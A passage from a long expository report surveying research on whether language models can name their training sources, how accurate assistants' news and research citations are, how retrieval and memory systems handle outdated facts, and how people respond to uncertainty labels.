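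To prove that a document caused an answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Kandpal and colleagues did this for whole groups of documents with a small model, but nobody can afford a training run for every claim. Influence functions estimate mathematically what removing a document would do, without retraining, but according to Liu and colleagues they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

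### Teaching a model to name its sources

Another approach is to create the record during training. The source-aware training study tried this with 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion weights on these documents. They then used half the documents to teach it to answer questions and give the identifier, and tested it on the other half.

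When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers. When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of the document, the model could rarely cite the source of an individual fact. It had apparently learned to connect the identifier with the document as a whole. Repeating the identifier also made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

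The test was also easier than real use. Each fact appeared in exactly one document. The software allowed only identifiers that existed, so the model could name the wrong source but not invent one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real text. They used 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers, along with invented documents that the model could not have seen. Each document's title served as its identifier, but adding the title to the end of the document hardly worked. On questions about scientific papers, a model with seven billion weights got only 2.4% of its citations right.

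The researchers therefore used other language models to generate practice material. Some questions named a document and asked about its contents. Others required an answer that combined several documents and cited a title for each statement. This material was seven times as long as the original text, and it raised the share of correct citations on the scientific papers to 32.6%. The share was between 24.4% and 30.9% on the other three sets of questions.

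A model that can name a text's title when shown the text may still fail to cite it when answering a question. In a separate test on the invented documents, the model with the practice material named the title of 95.2% of the documents when given the full text, but named the right title 54.2% of the time when given only a question and its own answer. Simply repeating the documents and their titles during training raised the first figure from 27.0% to 74.6%, but lowered the second from 7.8% to 6.0%.

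Huang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy on the scientific questions but gave no correct citations. The comparison is hardly fair, because nobody had taught GPT-4.1 this set of titles. On questions from Wikipedia, where the title is usually the name of the subject, 23.0% of its citations were correct.

In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to name the dataset behind an answer, which is easier than naming the document. They trained two models with eight billion weights on five datasets, ranging from medical advice to facts about invented authors, and gave each dataset its own tag. A special marker in the prompt makes the model add a tag to its answer. On questions the model had not seen in training, the tag was right about 96% of the time, averaged over the datasets.

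However, a separate classifier with only one billion weights did slightly better (about 98%) at identifying which dataset an answer came from. The datasets differ so much that an answer's topic reveals its source, so a high score doesn't show that a model retains information about where it learned something. Mo and colleagues argue that models do retain it, because the tags stayed accurate when the models had to answer with a single letter, while the outside methods failed. But the models still received the question, which reveals the topic, while the outside methods apparently received little more than the letter.

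Their test of answers that combine two sources is also lenient. The model made ten attempts at each question, and the researchers counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, no matter how many wrong tags appeared too. The model succeeded more than 99% of the time by this rule, but a reader given four tags for one claim would not know which two were correct.

| Method | Weights in main tests | Labelled training material | What the model names | Correct |
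|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-aware training | 1.1 billion | 100,000 synthetic documents | A document | 47% of correct answers |
| Cite Pretrain | 3 and 7 billion | 390 million tokens, mostly real text | A document | 24–33% of citations (larger model) |
| DebugLM | 8 billion | Five datasets | A dataset | 96% of test questions |

These methods have been tested at a much smaller scale than that of a model like Claude or GPT. Olmo 2's training text is about 12,000 times as long as the text that Huang and colleagues used. If the practice material grew in proportion, Olmo 2 would need more than 30 trillion tokens of it. A developer could reduce the cost by labelling only sources it considers reliable, such as Wikipedia, as the source-aware training study suggests. But readers most need sources for obscure claims, which often come from pages outside such a selection. Mo and colleagues leave open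 whether their tags would still work with millions of overlapping sources.

### What a training source would add to a label

The most useful addition would be a date for each claim. The earlier estimate of a 50% chance that Marta Valadouro was still transport minister was based on the time since June 2025, when the training text ended. If the newest page naming her was from December 2023, the count should start then. By December 2026, three years would have passed, and the same decay formula would give a 26% chance.

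A label could give the kind of source, since a ministry's own website is better evidence for a minister's name than a forum post is. It could also give the number of independent sources, but software would first have to trace copied reports back to their origin. OLMoTrace doesn't do this, and it shows at most ten documents per match, which would also limit the count.

For most models, outsiders can't attempt any of this because the training data is secret. Developers could, because OLMoTrace works for anyone who has a model's full data. But Liu and colleagues point out that such a tool makes copyrighted text, personal information and offensive material in the data easier to find, which gives developers a reason not to offer it.

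Tracing a claim is also difficult because a model merges information from many texts, so a well-known fact such as Portugal's capital has no single source. A label could at best summarise the sources. QuCo-RAG counts how often names appear together, but this doesn't show whether the texts containing them support the claim.

Dates are often missing or wrong, too. Many web pages have none, and a developer may know only when it collected a page. Titles can also be missing or useless, so Huang and colleagues had a language model write titles for the Common Crawl pages. In principle, a developer could use DebugLM's tags to mark years instead of datasets. That would probably be much harder, because text from 2023 and 2024 covers largely the same topics.

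### Citations in news answers

Assistants with web search avoid these difficulties by citing pages they have just fetched. Such a citation can still fail if the page doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or is out of date.

All three failures appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions the assistant had added. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

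The 31% includes answers with wrong citations, but also answers that gave no sources or made unverifiable claims about them. Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to the false attributions. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to CBC News" without linking to anything from CBC. People who ask without this instruction may see fewer false attributions.

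Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all invented links, some to pages on the broadcasters' own websites. A month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope, and cited the Wikipedia article about Yle for part of its answer. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a real BBC article that said so, but the article was from 2006.

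The study lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but gives no separate figure for it. The serious cases should be among the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems. Finding newer information didn't always help. One Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date he died.

On the BBC's own questions, the share of the assistants' answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, although the methods differed slightly. The broadcasters have been looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

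A later test found far fewer outdated answers, but it asked different questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026, based on same-day BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots answered 88% correctly. Of the 1,497 errors the researchers classified, only 27 (1.8%) involved outdated information or confused dates, or about 0.2% of all 12,600 answers.

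Some old sources may be counted under another category, however. In 32.7% of the errors, the chatbot had found a relevant page whose details differed from those in the BBC story. One question in Hindi was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC article gave 7%, but English-language sources gave 10–12%, for a different scope and time. A chatbot that accurately cited one of those sources would still have given the wrong answer.

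Whether an answer cited a page was a poor guide to whether it was right. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship between citation rate and accuracy.

The company Forum AI got worse results when it asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three different faults, so it is little help in judging citations.

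### Invented sources

Citing a page that doesn't exist is the easiest failure to measure, because software can test for it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems cited. When an address didn't work, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and then gone offline. If not, they counted the address as invented.

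By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented. The highest rate came from Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Of its addresses, 18.5% didn't work and 13.3% were apparently invented. For OpenAI's agent, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%, so most of its dead links had once been real pages. Rao and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page it never saved would count as invented.

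Dead links were unusually common in medicine. On a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's medical links were dead, compared with 4.0% of its mathematics links. The medical rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were lower, at 7.1% and 5.3%.

This failure is also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let the models test their own links and replace the bad ones, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a website blocked it, but in a sample of these, most were live.

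### Real sources that don't support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by AI agents working on biomedical research questions. Only about 35 (0.7%) pointed to a paper or clinical trial that didn't exist, though GLM-5.1 invented about 15% of its identifiers, mainly trial registration numbers that it gave from memory. Of the real sources, 15.9% didn't support the claim. At these rates, 1,000 citations would include about 7 invented sources and 158 real ones that don't support the claim, so checking only whether sources exist would catch about 7 of the 165 bad citations.

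*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates when it tested 14 models as research agents on 130 research questions. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether the page supported the specific claim. A language model judged the last two. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
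|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Some of these failures probably come from the method. If several sentences shared one citation at the end, the software applied it to all of them, even if it belonged only to the last. The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page when checking its topic. If the same limit applied when checking support, the judge would have missed anything further down. The true rates of support are therefore probably higher, but these flaws don't as easily explain the large differences between models.

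More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up details when they have to combine many pages. They tested only two models, but the result is a reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of quality.

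A citation can be real but come from an unrelated field. *BizSage* (September 2026) introduces an agent for business research and compares its literature surveys with those of other systems. Its developers checked every citation in twenty surveys per system against a register of publications, and people reviewed those without a match. They found no invented sources among BizSage's 894 citations, but found five in surveys by the agent InternAgent-1.5 and two in surveys by another agent, EvoScientist. About 40% of InternAgent's real citations were to papers from unrelated fields. The developers were auditing their own product, and they checked whether the cited papers were relevant but not whether they supported particular claims.

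### Sound sources that are out of date

An old source can pass all of these checks. Suppose the assistant looks up the Portuguese transport minister and cites a 2024 newspaper article that names Valadouro, who left office in 2025. The link works, the article is on topic and it supports the claim, so Onweller and colleagues would count the citation as a success. It would also pass the checks in OpenBioRQ.

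None of these audits measures how often this happens. The date on the page wouldn't be enough to measure it, because an old source can still be right. The checker would also have to consider how quickly the fact tends to change, then look for a newer page that contradicts the old one.

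## Does looking things up keep answers current?

A web search gives a model text from after its training, but the answer can still be out of date. Suppose someone asks the assistant in the Lisbon example who Portugal's transport minister is, with web search on. The assistant first has to decide to search. A search engine then ranks the matching pages from its stored copies, some of which are old. Finally, the model has to resolve any conflict between those pages and its stored knowledge. A failure at any of these steps can lead the assistant to name Marta Valadouro, who left office in 2025.

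### Deciding whether to search

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested when five commercial models use their own search tools. Half of the 400 multiple-choice questions concerned news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half tested textbook knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 1% of the textbook questions and at least 90% of the news questions. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. It was right 38 of the 39 times it searched, but it neither searched nor answered on most of the other news questions. Its prompt included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but Grok's prompt included the same sentence.

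GPT-5 mini and Grok searched more often when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent". They searched on 98–99% of the news questions with such a cue and 77–82% of those without. More than half of the news questions had a cue, but only one textbook question did. "Who is Portugal's transport minister?" has none. It may also be harder than the questions in this test because the assistant already has a confident answer, whereas the test questions mostly concern new facts that a model has little reason to be confident about.

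Developers' instructions may not help in such cases. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces search instructions extracted from GPT-4.1 mini. They tell the model to search for information that changes often, for costly decisions such as travel, for obscure facts, and whenever it would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be out of date. But a model that doesn't detect that its knowledge is out of date won't refuse for that reason, so the last rule won't apply. Other software can decide when to search instead, looking up whatever tends to change or, like QuCo-RAG, whatever the training text rarely mentions.

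### Laws amended after training

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) measured how much searching helps in answering questions about German law. In one of its 312 questions, a tenant objects to a termination notice by email in February 2025. Before 1 January 2025 the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since then an email has been enough. The question gives the date but doesn't mention that the law has changed.

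Prior and colleagues compared stored knowledge, web search and a database of dated statutes on 115 such questions, all about laws amended after the models' cutoffs. In the database method, software took the date from the question, removed versions of the law not in force on that date, and gave the model the remaining paragraphs that best matched the question. The table shows how often the model reached a fully correct conclusion and how often it applied the right version of the law.

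| Source | ChatGPT-5.1, conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1, version | Claude Sonnet 3.7, conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Dated database | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a conclusion can be right by luck. When ChatGPT-5.1 answered from stored knowledge, its reasoning was never fully correct, and it never declined to answer. Web search barely helped, perhaps partly because the model decided for itself whether to search. The dated database had an advantage over the web because it held the same six statutes that the questions came from. But accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of the questions, so the filter also helped.

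Other questions in the set concern old cases, where the newest version of a law may not be the right one. In one, a police officer ordered a blood test in March 2017, five months before a new law allowed him to do so without a judge's order. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (out of 1) on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones. With stored knowledge or the dated database, they showed no significant gap. Prior and colleagues suspect that web search tends to return current versions of a statute even when the question is about the past.

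### Old copies

Many company assistants answer from copies of the company's records instead of searching the web, and each copy is only as current as its last refresh. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulates a company whose staff, software licences, prices and contracts change from day to day. The simulation logs every change, so the researchers can look up the right answer for any date. They count a wrong answer as a freshness error if it was right when the system last copied the data, and as a reasoning error if it was wrong then too.

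The system copied staff and licence records daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. Singh and colleagues asked it 180 questions, either one day or 28 days after the first copy, and repeated the test with the refreshes switched off.

| Refreshes | Freshness errors after 1 day | Freshness errors after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| On | 7 | 4 |
| Off | 7 | 45 |

With refreshes on, the time since the system first built its cache made no difference. This is almost true by definition, because the system copies each record every day, so no record is more than about a day old. Singh and colleagues present this result as a warning to other researchers, since they had designed their own benchmark around the age of the cache.

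With refreshes on, all four errors at 28 days involved prices. None involved contract terms, although those copies were 29 days old, because contracts rarely change. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. If a price changes every 70 days on average, a copy refreshed weekly has about a 10% chance of being wrong by the end of the week. If a contract term changes every ten years, a 30-day-old copy has less than a 1% chance of being wrong. This is the decay formula from earlier, with the age of the copy in place of the time since training.

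Staleness caused few of the system's errors while the refreshes were on. The system got 63 of the 180 questions wrong at 28 days, and only four of those were freshness errors. The data is synthetic and the test used one model, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

### Old pages that rank first

Retrieval software often turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks texts by how closely their numbers match the question's. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) warns that this can put outdated pages at the top, because the ranking ignores time.

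Similarity scores can't show whether two texts disagree. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared statements with contradictions and rewordings of them. On average, the contradictions had a similarity of 0.81 to the original and the rewordings 0.80. The test included only 22 contradictions and 32 rewordings, but the reason for the result applies more widely. A contradiction can differ from the original by one number, as in "The service runs on port 8000" and "The service runs on port 8080", while a rewording may change most of the sentence.

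Sorting retrieved text by date can reduce outdated answers, but it can also push out relevant text. In a later test, reported in Yadav's *When Old Facts Return* (2026), software sorted the retrieved statements by when they had arrived. The share of answers with an outdated value fell from 36% to 1%. However, the model now attempted only 72 of the 130 questions, probably because the newest statements were about other things, and its overall accuracy fell from 62% to 51%.

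Ranking documents by both date and relevance works better. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, found that this reduced by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of right answers that old documents overturned. The gain was small when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could move the outdated document up the ranking. Dates are also easy to fake. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models ranked passages higher when they carried newer dates, even though the dates were invented and the text was unchanged.

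### When a page contradicts the model

If an old page reaches a model, the model may abandon a right answer because of it. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the accepted answer had changed. For example, doctors once recommended vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, but official guidance later withdrew or narrowed that advice. The researchers first asked each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again and included a real but outdated recommendation with its year.

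The document overturned 30% of a small Llama model's right answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's when the prompt gave no instruction about it. Those figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 was right on at least 92% of the questions without a document, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine. The main description of that test doesn't make clear whether the prompt included the same instruction. If it did, the model was partly following that instruction. Many developers do give such instructions, though, because they want the assistant to rely on their documents.

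Lai and Huang (2026) tested the effect of instructions in more detail in *FutureBench*, using invented passages instead of old ones. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021, and gave it a passage with a false name, the Freedom First Caucus. The model correctly answered the America First Caucus when the prompt let it use both the passage and its own knowledge. It gave the false name when a second prompt asked it to check whether the passage was trustworthy and then answer from it or abstain.

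This second prompt raised the share of false answers that o4-mini adopted from 33.9% to 87.0% across 1,827 questions about events before the cutoff. A passage can be consistent, relevant and still false, so the check often finds nothing wrong, and the instruction to answer from the passage keeps the model from using its own knowledge. The prompt also made models too cautious about true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy on these fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained.

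A third prompt warned the models that passages might be misleading and told them to trust their own knowledge first. With this prompt, the models recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers they had lost under the second prompt, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point.

These questions were about past events, so their answers don't change. The same prompt could be harmful when the question is who holds a ministerial post, because a model that puts its own knowledge first may still name Valadouro despite a correct report of her resignation. Neither study directly tests outdated knowledge against a newer page, but no fixed rule about which source to trust can be right for both the caucus and the minister. The model needs to determine whether the fact can change and whether the page is newer than its own information.

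### Recording two dates

A record of a changing fact should include both the date the fact became true and the date the system recorded it. Database designers have kept these dates separate since the 1980s. For example, if a website's developers change its automatic logout time from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds on 20 May, and a coding assistant reads the new setting on 1 June, the assistant's record should include both dates.

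| Value | True from | True until | Assistant learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 seconds | 1 March | 20 May | 3 March |
| 3,600 seconds | 20 May | Still true | 1 June |

An answer of 1,800 on 25 May was wrong, but the second date shows that the assistant couldn't yet have known that. If each record had only one date, nobody could later tell this error from a mistake in reasoning.

Yadav's MemStrata, a memory system for AI agents, keeps such records with a simple rule. It splits each new statement into a subject (the logout setting), a relation (is set to) and a value (3,600 seconds). It then looks for a current record with the same subject and relation. If it finds none, it stores the statement as a new fact. If it finds one with the same value, it treats the statement as a repeat. If the value differs, it gives the old record an end date, links it to its replacement and makes the new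 record current. Later searches use only current records, so the old value never reaches the model. The rule doesn't depend on similarity or on a language model's judgement.

When the model had to answer, ordinary retrieval gave an outdated value for 15% to 40% of questions in four tests with changing facts about software, and MemStrata did so for at most 3%. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026) then tested both on real corrections from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found rates of about 36% for ordinary retrieval and almost zero for MemStrata.

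However, the rule applies to few changes. Of 707 real corrections, only 130 (18%) replaced one clear value with another. The rest mostly altered how a program works, which doesn't fit into a subject, a relation and a value. The comparison also favours MemStrata, which Yadav's company develops. Ordinary retrieval gave the model two contradictory statements without dates or any other sign of which was current, while MemStrata used the order in which they arrived. When Yadav later gave a language model the statements in order and told it to prefer recent ones, it did no better, but the model was small, with seven billion weights. All these tests used order of arrival in place of both dates, so the advantage of keeping the dates separate remains untested.

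### Changes that nobody states

MemStrata's rule works only if someone makes a new statement about the same thing, and people often don't. In Chao, Bai and colleagues' *STALE* (2026), a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day. Months later, the user mentions that they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop assuming that the user cycles.

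The benchmark has 400 such cases, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions each. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the user still rides every day and asks for a maintenance plan. The third just asks for a commuting plan for the week. The table shows the percentage of good answers from three systems. CUPMEM is the researchers' own memory system, which uses GPT-4o-mini.

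| System | Direct question | False assumption | Practical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

Gemini scored 55.2% overall, the best of the nine ordinary models. It usually recognised that the old fact no longer held when asked, but rarely objected when the user assumed it was still true. People who don't know that a fact has changed will make that assumption in their questions, so this weakness affects the people who need the correction.

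Chao and colleagues found that retrieving the new information wasn't enough for LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. On the direct questions, it ranked the old fact first 88.2% of the time and the new one first 5.2% of the time. On the questions with a false assumption, it failed in 99.0% of the cases where it had retrieved the new information. The problem began when the new information arrived, because LightMem often found the related old entries but classified only 3.3% of them as needing an update.

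CUPMEM makes this decision when it stores new information. It looks for older entries that the new information might affect, even indirectly, and marks each as current or stale. If an old fact no longer holds and nothing has replaced it, the system marks the current state as unknown. This helped greatly with false assumptions, but CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on practical requests.

Some of the cases may be too demanding. In one, a user living in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved, but the user might be on holiday. A broken leg heals, so the mark on the cycling habit would need an end date.

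### Models as readers of labels

Yadav found evidence about quality labels by accident. An early version of one benchmark labelled old statements "[OUTDATED]". When Yadav removed the label, accuracy fell by 14 points for ordinary retrieval with re-ranking and by four points for MemStrata. The paper's main text calls 14 points the largest drop, but its appendix reports an 18-point drop for another baseline.

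Even a small model gave more right answers when a plain word in the text showed which statement was old. Yadav treats this mark as a flaw in the test, because it let systems that don't account for time find the right answer, but a quality label is meant to help systems in this way.

Ahmed and colleagues showed that the content of the label matters. They gave four models the same old recommendation with two different current dates, one when the recommendation still applied and one when it no longer did. When the prompt gave no end date for the recommendation, the models changed their answers little. When it did, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence, and in all 50 when it was in a table. The small models improved less.

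The models' response to dates alone isn't unreasonable, since an old guideline may still be in force. An end date shows whether it is, but somebody has to know that date and add it to the document.

It may be better still to leave the old value out. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav gave a model either only the current value or a note of the form "was A; is now B". Accuracy was 95.4% with the current value alone and 84.6% with the note, and outdated answers rose from 0.8% to 14.6%. A person would hardly make this mistake, and a larger model might not either. A system could include the history only when someone asks about the past.

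### What dates can't settle

A new page can repeat an old fact. Yadav tested this by having MemStrata read all the old statements again after the new ones. MemStrata treated each repeated statement as a new change and restored the old value, so its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.8%. Ordinary retrieval did better, at 53.1%.

Yadav then added a rule that a retired value can never become current again, which brought accuracy back to 97.7%. But sometimes a value does return. If the website's developers go back to 1,800 seconds, the system will keep answering 3,600 under the new rule. It sees the values 1,800, then 3,600, then 1,800, whether it has reread an old file or the developers have changed the setting back. Since the input is identical, any fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. A more capable model would still need further evidence, such as a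 log entry showing that someone changed the setting. Likewise, a web page from December 2026 that names Valadouro as minister may be a copy of an old article, or she may be back in office.

A record can also miss a change. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards. Each model saw the titles, dates and summaries of the cited standard and a newer one, and usually a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. With a complete record, each model caught at least 47 of the 48 citations of replaced standards. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught.

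| Model | No record | Record shows "in force" | Record shows "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the incomplete record than with none. They had access to both standards and had usually been able to infer the replacement, but they followed the record instead. "No replacement recorded" is true, but it should leave a careful reader less sure than "in force" does. The models treated the two much alike, whereas charts use a separate category to distinguish "unassessed" from "good."

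The warning helped three of the models, but it also brought back false alarms. Some of the newer standards only amended the older one, which remained in force. With the incomplete record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of 48 citations of these older standards, but with the warning it flagged eight, as many as with no record. The models apparently went back to judging by the texts instead of weighing them against the record. The dates of the two standards couldn't distinguish an amendment from a replacement, because both are newer than the original.

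Finally, an answer can go out of date before the user acts on it. In an invented example from Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat's *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026), an assistant recommends a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces work that will cut the power to the restaurant's district from 19:50.

The decay formula also limits how much lookups can help. If a price lasts ten days on average and the user buys three days after the answer, even perfectly fresh information has at most a 74% chance of still being right. Only news that arrives after the answer can improve on that, so Merimi and colleagues propose that the assistant keep a list of its open recommendations and the events that would change each one. In their simulations, a model that received such news changed its recommendation in at least 91% of cases. Some models also changed recommendations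 when they shouldn't have. Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan when the disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of those plans.

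## Do people act on the labels?

Some claims remain in doubt after a web search, and a quality label alerts the reader to that doubt. The label helps only if the reader acts on it, for example by looking up a minister's name before using it.

### When checking pays

Checking every claim would often cost more than the errors do. A check is worthwhile if

chance of error × cost of the error > cost of checking.

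Suppose someone is using the Lisbon answer to write a speech, and each wrong fact would do €20 of harm. Looking up the capital or the minister takes a minute, worth about 50 cents. Confirming the engineer's birthday requires an archive request, which costs €15.

| Claim | Chance of error | Expected cost of the error | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon is the capital | 1% | €0.20 | €0.50 | No |
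| Valadouro is transport minister | 51% | €10.20 | €0.50 | Yes |
| Quintão was born on 9 March 1871 | 51% | €10.20 | €15 | No; better to leave the date out |

A good label would lead this person to check one claim out of three. If they knew only the average chance of error (34%), they would look up the capital as well. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes wouldn't include even that average.

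The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only some errors, the expected saving shrinks in proportion. A search with a one in fifty chance of catching a wrong minister's name would save about 20 cents, which isn't worth the minute it takes.

People seem to respond to this trade-off. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that making checks more worthwhile can reduce overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers).

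Experiments on labels measure how reliable people say the assistant is (trust), how often their final answer matches the assistant's (agreement), how often they open a source or run their own search (checking), and how often they end up right (accuracy). A label can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a label that makes people agree less often raises their accuracy only if the answers they stop agreeing with are mostly wrong.

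### Marks on answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues measured all of these in a medical experiment in which half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each of the 192 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o-mini had written the AI's answers in advance, and everyone saw the same text. Participants could open the links in an answer or use a search panel beside it.

One group of 48 saw no marks. The second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each. The fourth saw words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

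| Marks | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participant's final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Word marks raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but this didn't help because agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

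Step marks left agreement alone but reduced checking. Participants with these marks searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for those without marks, and they opened fewer links. (The size of the drop in links is unclear. The paper gives this group's overall rate as 31.8%, but also gives 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, and an average can't be higher than both.)

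However, participants with marks chose better when to search. They searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, which fits the rule for checking. Participants without marks showed no significant difference. Searching more selectively didn't improve answers, probably because a search on a hard medical question often fails. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got half the questions right.

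The marks also lowered people's confidence in their own answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, it was 4.25 without marks, 4.09 with whole-answer marks and 3.96 with step marks. Confidence in the AI's answers and the trust participants reported at the end hardly differed between the groups.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the level of detail, because each group also had a different display and kind of score. The bar and the diagram used numbers that the model generated about itself, with adjustments for the diagram, while the shading used word probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method, and they compared the scores by hand to remove obvious conflicts. But the diagram's tidy summary of the arguments may be what stopped people from searching, and one participant in that group gave this explanation. A plain list of the same steps and numbers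 might not have had this effect.

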